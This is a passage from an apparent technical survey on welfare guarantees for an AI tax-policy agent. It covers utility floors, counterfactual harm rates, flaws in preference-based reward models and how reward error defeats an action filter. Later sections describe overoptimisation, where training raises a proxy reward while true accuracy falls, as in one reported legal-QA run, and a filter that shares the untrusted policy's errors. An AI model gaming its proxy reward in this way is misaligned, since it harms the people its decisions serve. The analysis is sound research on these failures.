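Action C lowers the first person's utility by 0.2 and raises average welfare by 0.3, so it passes if g is at least 0.4. If g = 0, the first person can veto it again. Unlike the plain baseline floors, this version needs utilities that are comparable between people, and someone has to choose g, which sets how much weight those who lose are expected to give to average welfare.

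### Maximising welfare above the floors

Wojtowicz and colleagues study systems that repeatedly choose between two options, such as two patients waiting for a kidney. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them, with a vector of weights θ_n for person n. For each choice, let α be the difference in features between the first and second option. A model's *impact* is

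ψ = average over all choices of α × (probability of choosing the first option − ½),

and person n's welfare is the product θ_n · ψ. Zero is what the person would get if a coin decided everything.

People's welfare depends on a model's parameters in a complicated way, but it is linear in the model's impact ψ, just as it is linear in the visit frequencies of a decision process. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts fill a convex polytope, although a model can only approach its boundary. Maximising total welfare subject to a floor θ_n · ψ ≥ b_n for each person n is therefore a linear program. Its solution is the same as that of maximising a weighted sum of utilities, with extra weight for exactly those people who would otherwise fall below their floors.

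A floor of zero for everyone is always feasible because coin tosses achieve it, and in the example with A and B, nothing else does. The highest common floor is the welfare of the worst-off person under the policy that is best for the worst-off. For a group floor, the designer uses the weighted sum of the members' preferences, which can hide one member's misery just as a national average can.

Another floor, also always feasible, is what each person would get from a *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random to decide each question. This baseline does not depend on current practice. The table shows how much of the best possible total welfare it loses in four sets of real choices. It also shows how often the fitted preferences predicted choices left out of the fitting.

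| Choices about | People in the prediction test | Correct predictions | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 77 | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Charitable food distribution | 19 | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Language-model responses | 2,387 | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Trolley problems | 200 | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where people disagree more. The loss also limits how much total welfare a designer could gain by starting from the random-dictatorship floors and optimising.

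Wojtowicz and colleagues used the language-model data to compare floors with three methods that have none: maximising total welfare, standard training on pooled feedback, and the random dictatorship. All three left some of the 2,387 people worse off than coin tosses would. The floors removed this harm but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of people whose floors were binding caused most of this loss.

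The guarantee covers the fitted preferences, which can differ from people's real ones. In the trolley data, the average logarithmic penalty for the predictions was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. A floor based on such a fit gives a person very little protection. People could also gain by exaggerating, because the method gives more weight to stronger reported preferences. The choices in this framework don't affect which choices come later, so a tax agent would also need the visit-frequency constraints.

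### Harm compared with what would have happened

A group can meet its floor on average while many members do worse than they would have otherwise. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) define a person as harmed if the chosen action leaves them with a worse outcome than a reference action would have. The *harm rate* is the probability of harm among people in the same observed state.

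They illustrate the idea with four patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms patients in half the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and harms patients in a quarter of cases.

The main objection is that nobody can observe such harm, because each patient receives only one treatment at a time. Suppose that surgery and medication each cure half of all patients. Choosing surgery harms nobody if both treatments cure the same half, but it harms 50% of patients if they cure opposite halves. Even a perfect randomised trial would give the same results in both cases.

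Li and colleagues answer by assuming how the two outcomes are related. In their main version, the outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and

harm rate = Φ((r′ − r)/√(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′)),

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation under the chosen action, r′ and σ′ are those under the reference action, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Data can reveal everything in this formula except ρ, so they recommend trying a range of values. The choice can matter a great deal. If the chosen action is better by 0.5 on average and both standard deviations are 1, the harm rate is 36% at ρ = 0, 13% at ρ = 0.9 and zero at ρ = 1. At ρ = −1 it is 40%.

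To learn a policy, they subtract β times the estimated harm rate from each outcome and then apply an ordinary reinforcement-learning method. They also describe a version that caps total discounted harm. For finite states and actions, this cap would add one more linear constraint on the visit frequencies. The cap can always be met, because an agent that always takes the reference action harms nobody by definition. It therefore privileges the status quo in the same way that baseline floors do.

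Li and colleagues tested the method on data for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible treatments. The ranges in the table cover ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| Penalises harm, β = 3 | 5.32 to 5.70 | 0.122 to 0.130 |
| Penalises harm, β = 5 | 5.09 to 5.25 | 0.081 to 0.113 |
| Penalises harm, β = 7 | 4.90 to 5.10 | 0.065 to 0.077 |
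| Historical treatment | 3.35 | 0.383 |

They describe harm as falling by about 70% with a comparable outcome. At the two higher penalties, harm falls by 58% to 76%, but the outcome also falls, by 13% to 19%.

These results are weaker evidence on the objection than they appear. The policy that ignores harm has a reported harm of 0.268 at all three values of ρ, and the historical figure doesn't change either. By the formula, a fixed policy's harm rate should generally change with ρ, so the evaluation probably used a single value throughout. The test also left out negative correlations, where harm is highest. The theoretical bounds don't make up for the missing evidence, because they assume that the estimated harm rate is close to the true one, and a wrong ρ can make that assumption false.

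Even if harm were observable, limiting it could be a mistake. Suppose surgery cures 60% of patients and medication 50%, independently of each other, and nobody can tell in advance who will benefit. Surgery then harms the 20% of patients whom only medication would have cured. A 10% cap on harm would therefore forbid giving every patient surgery, although every patient would reasonably choose it.

The measure also compares outcomes one step at a time. In the toy economy, the low tax rate gives the best first year, and no later action affects the depletion that follows. If everyone's utility equals average welfare, the low rate never harms anyone by this measure, even though it eventually ruins everyone. A measure based on whole futures would count this as harm, but it would need assumptions about how a person's whole life under one policy relates to their whole life under another.

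### Guarantees without comparing utilities

Setting the same utility floor for everyone means little unless utilities can be compared between people. Alamdari and colleagues avoid such comparisons by using only each person's own ranking of policies. They note that a person's behaviour reveals their utilities only up to an added constant and a positive scale factor.

The visit frequencies that satisfy the first two lines of the linear problem form a polytope, and each point in it represents a policy. A person's rank for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume made up of policies the person likes less than that one. These ranks make it possible to apply voting ideas to infinitely many policies.

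In the *proportional veto core*, x% of the people can veto x% of the policies. A coalition with a share s of the population blocks a policy if all its members prefer to it every policy in some set that fills at least 1 − s + ε of the volume of the policy space, where ε is a small tolerance. Alamdari and colleagues adapt an existing proof that there is always a policy no coalition blocks.

In the proof, the n people take turns striking out the remaining policies they like least. Each strikes out slightly less than 1/n of the original volume, so some policies remain at the end. Suppose a coalition could block one of these. Its members struck out only policies they like no better than this one, so all of those lie outside the set of policies they all prefer to it. But together they struck out more than s − ε of the volume, and at most s − ε lies outside that set, so no coalition can block a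 remaining policy.

In the example with A and B, the first person rules out policies that choose A less than half the time, and the second does the same for B. This leaves only an even split, whatever units the two people use for their utilities.

A veto over 1/n of the policies gives one person in a large country almost no protection. *Quantile fairness* instead requires a policy that is at or above a certain position in each person's own ranking. Alamdari and colleagues report much better guarantees for it in this setting than in elections with a finite list of candidates. A theorem of Branko Grünbaum makes this plausible. Any half-space that contains the centre of gravity of a convex body contains at least 1/e of its volume, so everyone likes the policy at the polytope's centre of gravity at least as much as about 37% of all policies, no matter how many people there are.

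However, volume depends on how the modeller lists the actions. If A appears twice under different names, there are more ways to choose A, and the policy in the veto core chooses B 29% of the time instead of 50%. Ranks also don't measure how good a life is. If 90% of the possible policies would ruin someone, a policy that this person ranks above 37% of the possible policies may still ruin them.

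## When human feedback measures something other than welfare

A ranking of policies doesn't show how much people gain or lose, and neither do the comparisons used to train most reward models. An agent that treats scores fitted to such data as welfare can therefore make mistakes that asking more people won't correct.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

Developers usually fit these scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

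P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

An assessor has a 50% chance of picking A if both options have equal scores, 73% if A's score is 1 higher, and 95% if it is 3 higher. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the collected answers most likely, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of ln(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) over all answers. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the answers determine only the differences between scores. We therefore can't use a reward model fitted this way to determine whether an option meets a welfare floor.

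The model suits a single person who sometimes makes mistakes. Fitting one set of scores to people who disagree causes a different problem. Suppose a population is choosing between two tax schedules.

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Mean welfare | 0.36 | 0.66 |

If everyone answers without error, 60% of the answers favour A, and the best fit is r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The reward model therefore ranks schedule A above schedule B, even though A breaches the per-period floor of 0.5 and B meets it. More answers would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

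No method of fitting the same answers can fix this. If the 60% had utilities of 0.9 for A and 0.0 for B, and the 40% had 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, the answers would be identical, but mean welfare would be 0.74 for A and 0.24 for B. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity arises unless the chance of preferring A is a linear function of the difference in utility.

Mistakes in the answers can improve the ranking. Suppose each person picks A with probability σ(η × (their utility for A − their utility for B)), where σ is the logistic function and a larger η means more reliable answers. At η = 5, the 60% who slightly prefer A often pick B, while the 40% who strongly prefer B almost never pick A. Only 38% of all answers favour A, so the reward model correctly ranks B higher. Once η exceeds about 16, it ranks A higher. Training assessors to answer more carefully could therefore make the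 ranking worse, because their errors were the only sign of how strongly they felt.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

With more than two options, the scores also depend on which pairs the assessors see. This follows from the link between reward models and Borda scores mentioned earlier. Here, an option's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random option from the pool used for comparisons. The link is an older result on voting, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied to human feedback. Halpern and colleagues trace its central identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

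At the best fit, changing one option's score slightly can't improve the fit, so the option's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so an option with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited answers, independent draws of the two options in each pair, and a model that can give every option its own score.

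Suppose a third schedule, C, gives the 60% a utility of 0.4 and the 40% a utility of 0.8. Everyone prefers B to C, while 60% prefer A to C. With error-free answers and equal shares of A, B and C in the comparison pool, the Borda scores are 0.57 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.30 for C, counting comparisons of an option with itself as ties. B now comes first, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. B beats A whenever C makes up more than 20% of the pool.

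Near-duplicates can therefore change the result. If the pool contains four almost identical versions of A, plus B and C, C's share falls to a sixth and A comes first again. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours, but the designer must choose how to measure closeness. They also report that many developers replace the answers on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. This ranks options by how many majority contests they win, so A comes first regardless of C's share, and a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous vote.

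Real reward models compute scores from features that options share, so they can't score every option independently. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that this allows an even more basic failure, in which a linear reward model can rank one option above another that every assessor prefers. A single set of weights has to fit all comparisons at once, and the weights that fit best overall may get the unanimous comparison wrong.

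### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a training method achieves as the number of answers grows without limit. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone answers according to their own utilities, with the same reliability η.

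They prove that if each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)).

This is 1.08 at η = 1, 2.5 at η = 5 and 5.0 at η = 10. The proof uses a population whose answers reveal nothing. At η = 5, for example, suppose 20% of people have utility 1 for one special option and 0 for all others, while 80% have utility 0 for the special option and 0.1 for each of the others. Every comparison then splits almost evenly, and adjusting the shares slightly makes the split exactly even. The special option gives an average utility of 0.20 and the others give 0.08, but no method can find the special one among many options except by luck.

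One method matches this limit. *Nash learning from human feedback* skips the scores and looks for a policy whose outputs people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any rival policy. Gölz and colleagues derive its guarantee from an inequality that holds for all utilities u and v between 0 and 1:

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η.

Let u be a person's utility from the Nash policy and v their utility from the best policy. The left side is at least zero when averaged over people and outputs, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. The Nash policy's average utility is therefore at least 4ℓ times the best policy's, which gives the limit of 1/(4ℓ) above.

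Nash learning has a good worst case, but it isn't better in every case. Sixty percent of people prefer A to each of the other two schedules, so with error-free answers Nash learning always chooses A, even when B has the highest Borda score.

The table gives the bounds for different methods. A *mismatch* means that the pool of options used for comparisons differs from the reference policy's outputs.

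| Method | Conditions | Worst-case distortion for large η |
|---|---|---|
| Any | One answer per person | At least about η/2 |
| Nash learning | With or without a reference policy | About η/2 |
| Standard reward model | No reference policy | At least about η, at most of order η² |
| Standard reward model | Reference policy, any mismatch | At least exponential in η |
| Clipped reward model | Mismatch limited by B | Of order ηB, up to logarithmic factors |
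| Clipped reward model | No mismatch | Of order η |

A variant of Gölz and colleagues' example illustrates the exponential case at η = 10. Two people in 10,000 have utility 1 for option Y and 0 for options X and Z. Everyone else has utility 0.1 for X, 0 for Y and 1 for Z. Z is a schedule that the government can hardly ever adopt, yet it makes up 99.995% of the comparison pool. Both X and Y nearly always lose to Z, but Y wins slightly more often (0.025% of the time against 0.022%) because the minority strongly prefers it. The reward model therefore scores Y above X. If the reference policy almost never chooses Z, a policy that has to stay close to it has little choice except between X and Y. It picks Y, which gives an average utility of 0.0002 instead of 0.1. The distortion can be unbounded at a fixed η if the options within a pair are not drawn independently.

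In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue that the mismatch, not the method itself, causes this exponential loss. They analyse a version that clips the fitted rewards, cutting off extreme scores, before training the policy. They assume that the logarithm of the ratio between an option's probabilities in the two distributions is at most B. If no option is more than 20 times as common in one distribution as in the other, B is about 3. Without mismatch, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open, so the two results are compatible. In their plain-language summary, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

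Even moderate distortion may be too much to guarantee a welfare floor. If the best schedule has a mean welfare of 0.66 and the floor is 0.5, the distortion must not exceed 1.32. The best possible method guarantees this only for η up to about 2, where people pick the better of two options just 60% of the time if the options differ by 0.2 in utility to them. As answers become fully reliable, the guarantee disappears. These bounds describe worst cases. The standard method ranks A and B correctly up to η = 16, for example, but an agent that sees only comparisons can't tell whether it is in a bad case.

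### Who answers

The assessors may also not represent the population. The sample sizes calculated for the near-optimal planner control only random error, so recruiting more assessors in the same biased way does not remove the bias.

How much bias matters depends on what the assessors report. With error-free comparisons of A and B, the ranking changes once the first group makes up more than half of the panel. If assessors truthfully report utilities instead, the panel's average ranks A above B only when the first group makes up more than 90% of it. Less bias is enough to get the floor wrong. If 84% of the panel comes from the first group, its average puts A's welfare at just over 0.5, when the true figure is 0.36.

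Pooling also gives more weight to people who answer more often. If the 40% answer twice as many questions each as everyone else, they supply 57% of the answers and B wins. Here the bias produces the better result, but it could just as easily have favoured A.

If the population shares of the two groups are known, reweighting can correct both problems. In the panel with 84% from the first group, each member of that group would get a weight of 0.6/0.84 = 0.71, and each member of the other would get 0.4/0.16 = 2.5. This works only if each group has members on the panel and they resemble the people in that group who didn't take part.

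### When people answer strategically

In the example with three equally common schedules, the reward model favours B when everyone answers honestly. But people in the 60% who prefer A can lower B's Borda score by falsely saying that they prefer C to B. A wins once just over 20% of the population does this. Each member of the 60% then gains 0.1, and each of the others loses 0.9.

The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows how general this problem is. Suppose a rule picks a single option from people's reported rankings, accepts any ranking, and has at least three possible outcomes. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship.

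People have an even stronger incentive to misreport when the agent asks for utilities. If the agent averages reports between 0 and 1, the 60% do best to report 1 for A and 0 for B, and the 40% do best to report the opposite. The averages are then 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With a floor of 0.5, the agent would approve A, which actually breaches the floor, and reject B, which meets it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer average such reports in their planner and assume that they are true.

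Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when utilities are linear in known features, a method is *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, exactly when other people's reports determine a menu of possible outcomes for each person and the method always delivers everyone's favourite from their own menu. Voting separately on each question the system will face satisfies this condition, and so does the random dictatorship. Both avoid the theorem's conclusion because preferences here have a restricted form and outcomes can be lotteries, unlike in the setting the theorem assumes.

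With two options, a menu consists of different probabilities of getting A. Anyone who prefers A picks the highest probability on their menu, whether they prefer A by 0.1 or by 0.9. A strategyproof method therefore can't use the strength of preferences here, unless people must give something up to express a strong preference. Majority voting chooses A, which gives the population a mean welfare of 0.36. The random dictatorship chooses A 60% of the time and gives 0.48. Both are below the floor, although B would give 0.66.

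Approximate honesty may be enough in practice, since a single answer rarely changes the result in a large population. Wojtowicz and colleagues point to Median-of-MLEs, a learner by Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) that is approximately strategyproof when people manipulate noisy comparisons. But a guarantee against individual misreporting doesn't automatically cover organised groups, which are a greater danger to a government than lone individuals.

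### Collecting more than comparisons

One remedy is to ask each person more than once. If everyone is indifferent between two options, half of the answers favour each, just as when the population is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Asking twice distinguishes these cases, because indifferent people contradict themselves half the time, while people with strong preferences almost never do. This works only if people answer afresh each time, since repeating a remembered answer adds no information.

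Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences are distributed, which lets a designer optimise any welfare function. Asking people to choose the best of three options can reveal similar information, and the time they take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

However, several answers per person help only if the method uses the additional information. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound still applies to any method that gives an option at most an equal share of probability when that option loses every majority contest. Standard reward models and Nash learning both have this property. To beat the bound, a method must keep track of which answers came from the same person and sometimes favor an option that a majority rejects in every comparison. Officials might find such a choice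 hard to defend.

Another remedy is to fit a separate reward model for each group. If the two groups in the example answer with the same reliability η, the fitted differences r(A) − r(B) are 0.1η and −0.9η. Their population-weighted sum is −0.3η, which correctly favours B and is proportional to the true welfare difference. This requires knowing who belongs to which group, and preferences must be similar within each group. The groups must also be equally reliable, because the method compares utilities between people by assuming that their errors are comparable. If the first group answered more than six times as reliably as the second, its mild preference would look strong enough to make A win.

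Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead train a single policy that can treat groups differently. Their algorithm keeps one lottery over the options for each group. It gives each person a mixture of their groups' lotteries, then updates those lotteries from the person's single comparison. With enough data, each group's distortion, measured against the best single lottery for that group, stays within Gölz and colleagues' optimal limit. The groups may overlap, but designers must specify them in advance, and the system must know each person's memberships during training and use. If a group's members share a favourite option that the policy is allowed to choose, that group's distortion approaches 1.

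They tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, treating the ratings as utilities and simulating one comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off of six groups averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for choosing coffees at random. Nash learning, which trains one policy for everyone, thus left the worst-off group worse off than no training. The theory doesn't explain the algorithm's improvement, because it guarantees nothing for error-free comparisons, which the main test used. The theory's guarantee also requires far more data than the test had. With four options, six groups and the test's limit on divergence from the reference, it takes about 190,000 answers from a group to reduce the guaranteed error in that group's preference margin to 0.1, which corresponds to a utility loss of up to 0.04 at η = 5.

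Serving groups differently works well for a chatbot or a coffee shop. If the 60% could have schedule A and the 40% could have schedule B, mean welfare would be 0.72, higher than under either schedule alone. But the whole population shares one tax schedule, so the designer still has to weigh the groups against each other.

Brodkey and colleagues also describe work by Latham and Moharrami (2026) that is closer to this problem. It maximises the population's welfare subject to minimum levels for protected groups, using separate feedback from the population and from each group. It assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The features then supply the zero point that comparisons lack, so the protection depends on how the designer defined the features. Setting minimum levels that are meaningful without those definitions would require a different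 kind of question, such as whether people find a given state acceptable at all.

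## How reward-model error becomes lost welfare

Even if designers could put a learned reward on the same scale as welfare, so that a score of 0.55 meant a welfare of 0.55, it would still be wrong in some situations. How much welfare is lost depends on how large the errors are and on whether the agent's decisions lead to those situations.

### Errors that are small everywhere

In the favourable case, the learned reward r̂ differs from the true reward r by at most η for every state and action. (Here η stands for this error, not for the reliability of people's answers.) For any fixed policy, the agent then misjudges each year's welfare by at most η, so it misjudges discounted welfare by at most

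η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ).

If the world model is perfect, the earlier argument about an inaccurate simulator still applies. The learned reward may underrate the truly best policy and overrate the policy it ranks highest, each by at most η/(1 − γ), so the agent loses at most 2η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and a reward error of at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

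The toy economy shows that the bound can be exact. Choosing the low tax rate gives 27 instead of 60, a loss of 33. Under the bound, a loss this large requires η to be at least 1.65. If r̂ adds 1.65 to every booming or depleted year and subtracts 1.65 from every steady year, the low and middle rates both score 43.5, so the agent may choose the low rate and lose the full 33.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer use a general bound for imperfect action values, 2α/(1 − γ), which is weaker here. Since α is η/(1 − γ), it allows a loss of 2η/(1 − γ)², ten times as much at γ = 0.9. It is weaker because it also covers estimates that are inconsistent with each other. Here the estimates are consistent because they all come from a single reward function.

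A constant error does not affect the ranking, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, but it can make a future appear to meet a welfare floor that it misses. At γ = 0.9, a constant error of 0.2 adds 2 to every discounted total, so a future worth 4 appears to be worth 6, which is above a floor of 5.

### The margin that a learned reward requires

When a learned reward replaces the assessors' reports, each action value can be wrong by a further η/(1 − γ). The action filter has to add this to its existing margin α, so its condition becomes

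Q̂ ≥ γω + U_max + α + η/(1 − γ).

Designers can cut off learned rewards below U_min or above U_max, which never increases their error. No score can then exceed W_max, and the filter blocks every action once

α + η/(1 − γ) > γ(W_max − ω).

For utilities between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ω = 5, the right-hand side is 4.5. Even if α is zero, the filter blocks everything once η exceeds 0.45.

The error limit of 0.45 is almost half the scale, but it assumes a society in which every future year could be perfect. The threshold is 5.5 + 10η, so if the best available action scores 6, the filter blocks it once η exceeds 0.05.

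Errors in the world model reduce welfare more than errors in the reward model. The next table shows how large each error can be, if the other is zero, before the filter must block everything. The floor is set halfway between the lowest and highest possible discounted welfare.

| γ | Error in the learned reward | Probability the world model assigns to the wrong next states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 6.3% |
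| 0.9 | 0.45 | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.25% |

A reward error misstates one year's welfare. If it recurs every year, the total error is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), but the range of discounted welfare grows by the same factor, so the tolerable reward error hardly depends on γ. A transition error gets society's next state wrong, and the future from that state may be worth up to ΔU/(1 − γ) more or less. If this error recurs every year, its effect is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) again.

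Errors in the world model and the reward model use up the same margin. At γ = 0.9, a world model with a divergence of 0.0005 nats uses 3.16 of the available 4.5, which leaves room for a reward error of about 0.13.

### Errors that are small on average

Nobody can check a learned reward in every state, so developers usually measure its error on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Let D(s, a) be the share of the data that concerns action a in state s, and let e be the average of |r̂ − r| over the data.

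Suppose a tax schedule ruins the country, giving a true welfare of 0 every year, but r̂ scores it at 1. This schedule makes up 0.1% of the data, and r̂ is exactly right about every other schedule, the best of which gives 0.99. The average error is 0.001, which most developers would consider excellent. But an agent that maximises r̂ chooses the ruinous schedule every year, so at γ = 0.9 the population's discounted welfare is 0 instead of 9.9. The average error measures how wrong r̂ is about a schedule drawn at random from the data, whereas the agent picks the schedule with the highest score.

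Selecting the highest-scoring schedule is a problem even without such a gross error. If 1,000 schedules all have a true welfare of 0.6 and r̂ makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.92 on average. The agent loses no welfare by choosing that schedule, since all are equally good, but it would wrongly conclude that the schedule meets a welfare floor of 0.8.

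An average error does limit the loss if the data cover everything. If every state-action pair has a probability of at least m in the data, an error of x in any one pair adds at least mx to the average. No error can then exceed e/m, and putting this in place of η limits the loss to

2e/(m(1 − γ)).

The factor of 2 is unnecessary. r̂ cannot underrate the best policy by the full e/m and also overrate the chosen one by that much, because both errors count towards the same average. The errors across all pairs add up to at most e/m, and the discounted time that two policies spend in any pair differs by at most 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most e/(m(1 − γ)). In the example with the ruinous schedule, this bound is 10 and the actual loss is 9.9.

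The bound weakens as m shrinks. With a million state-action pairs, m can't be more than one in a million, so limiting the loss to 10% of the welfare range requires an average error below 10⁻⁷ of the range of yearly welfare. With infinitely many states, m is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

### Low test error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call a low average error combined with a large loss an *error-regret mismatch*. They measure regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and error as a fraction of the range of the true reward. They call a data distribution "safe" if every reward function with an average error of at most e leads only to policies with regret below a chosen limit L. Safety in this sense is a property of the training data and doesn't involve a welfare floor.

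In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri, the paper's first author, states the theorems formally. Two of them are encouraging:

- If the data give every state-action pair a positive probability, they are safe for some e above zero (Theorem 3.1).
- It is enough that e < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range of discounted reward/range of reward) × m × L (Proposition 3.2).

The second condition limits the loss to √2 × e/(m(1 − γ)), which lies between the two bounds derived above. Fluri et al. prove that their condition is tight up to a factor of √2, so the dependence on m is unavoidable.

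Two other results fix e first and then ask which data are safe:

- The data are unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the pairs it visits have a total probability below e (Proposition 3.3).
- If there are at least 1/e policies with a regret of at least L, and no two of them ever visit the same pair, then all data distributions are unsafe (Corollary 3.4).

The proposition holds because a reward model can match the true reward everywhere except on the pairs that the bad policy visits, where it gives the maximum reward. The model's average error is then less than e, and the bad policy is optimal under it. The corollary follows because the bad policies visit non-overlapping sets of pairs. The probabilities of these sets can't add up to more than 1, so at least one set must have probability e or less.

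A tax agent could plausibly meet the corollary's conditions. Five income brackets with ten possible rates each give 100,000 schedules. If 1,000 of them would be ruinous when applied every year, no choice of training data is safe at an average error of 0.1%. Collecting more examples would help only by reducing the average error.

For any given data that cover everything, a small enough test error e guarantees low regret. No fixed e guarantees this for all data, because the data may hardly cover some bad policy. Fluri et al. also show that the safe distributions are exactly those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities (Theorem 3.5). Working out these inequalities requires knowing the true reward, so nobody can use them to check real training data.

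The paper also covers training with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If the data give every pair a positive probability and the average error is small enough, the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy is already optimal under the true reward with the penalty included (Theorem 4.1). But the data are unsafe for any L below 1 if the pairs visited by some deterministic worst policy have a total probability of at most e/(1 + C), where C is a finite constant that depends partly on the penalty (Theorem 4.2).

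Theorem 6.1 shows the same failure for reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty, where people compare answers produced by the reference policy itself. The theorem applies whenever each prompt has a bad enough answer that the reference policy is unlikely enough to give. Fluri expects language models to meet this condition, because they concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of all possible answers. His example is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such an answer hardly ever appears in the training data, so a reward model can score it highly with almost no increase in its average error.

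All of these are worst-case results. A data distribution counts as unsafe if there is even one bad reward function, however unlikely training is to produce it. Neural networks may well extend what they learn from common tax schedules to similar rare ones, and Fluri himself calls the results weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. That seems a fair description of how likely failure is in practice. But a low average error alone still doesn't guarantee safety, because the agent may have found one of the exceptions where the error is large.

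### How a destructive action passes the filter

In the toy economy with a floor of 40, the action filter correctly blocks the low tax rate because its score of 27 is below the threshold of 45.

Now suppose only 0.1% of the training data concern depleted societies, and the learned reward puts their welfare at 6 a year instead of 2. This adds 0.004 to the average error, on a welfare scale from 2 to 9. The low rate now scores 9 + 0.9 × 60 = 63, well above the threshold, so the filter approves it.

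A policy trained on the same reward will also propose it, since the middle rate scores only 60. The same error then affects both the untrusted policy and the filter meant to catch its mistakes. A separate reward model for the filter would help only if that model were right about depletion, which is doubtful if its training data also contain few depleted societies.

The filter doesn't detect the mistake afterwards either. In the depleted state, every tax rate scores 60, so the filter keeps approving actions although no policy can achieve welfare above 20. New reports from the people living there could correct the learned reward, but they couldn't reverse the depletion, which is permanent in this economy.

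A margin based on the largest error would have prevented this. That error is 4, so the threshold would rise by 40, to 85. The filter would then block the low rate, but also the middle and high rates. A margin based on the average error would raise the threshold by only 0.04, which wouldn't change the filter's decisions. The designers therefore need to know how far r̂ overrates the worst states, which are also the states people have judged least often. Underrating a state can make the filter too strict but can't make it approve a destructive action.

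### Overoptimisation in trained systems

*Overoptimisation* is training that keeps raising the learned reward while the true reward falls. In the standard experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model so that they could measure the true reward exactly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then declined. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites later work in which the true reward can also improve throughout, decline at once, or decline before it improves.

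*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a steep decline in a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer legal questions. The table shows three early checkpoints from a 476-step run, with true accuracy measured on 84 questions held back from training.

| Step | Approximate KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
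| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that the original model had answered correctly, and only 4 right that the original had got wrong. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Over the same training, the answers became longer and gained citations and legal jargon, which made them look more professional. This is one training run on one task, and the checkpoint test is small, but the drop on the 320 questions is far too large to be chance. Accuracy was already falling at a divergence below 0.01 nats.

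Where the errors lie seems to matter more than how many there are. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxy rewards that reversed the ranking within either the best or the worst share of responses. When the proxy was wrong about the best responses, performance could look acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed as the divergence grew. Ranking the high-quality responses correctly was enough to guide training well. This is plausible for an agent that only maximises the proxy, since it ends up choosing responses with the highest scores. An action filter needs more than a correct ranking of the best responses. The part of the experiment that reversed the worst responses doesn't cover a disastrous action that the proxy scores as excellent, because those responses all still had low scores.

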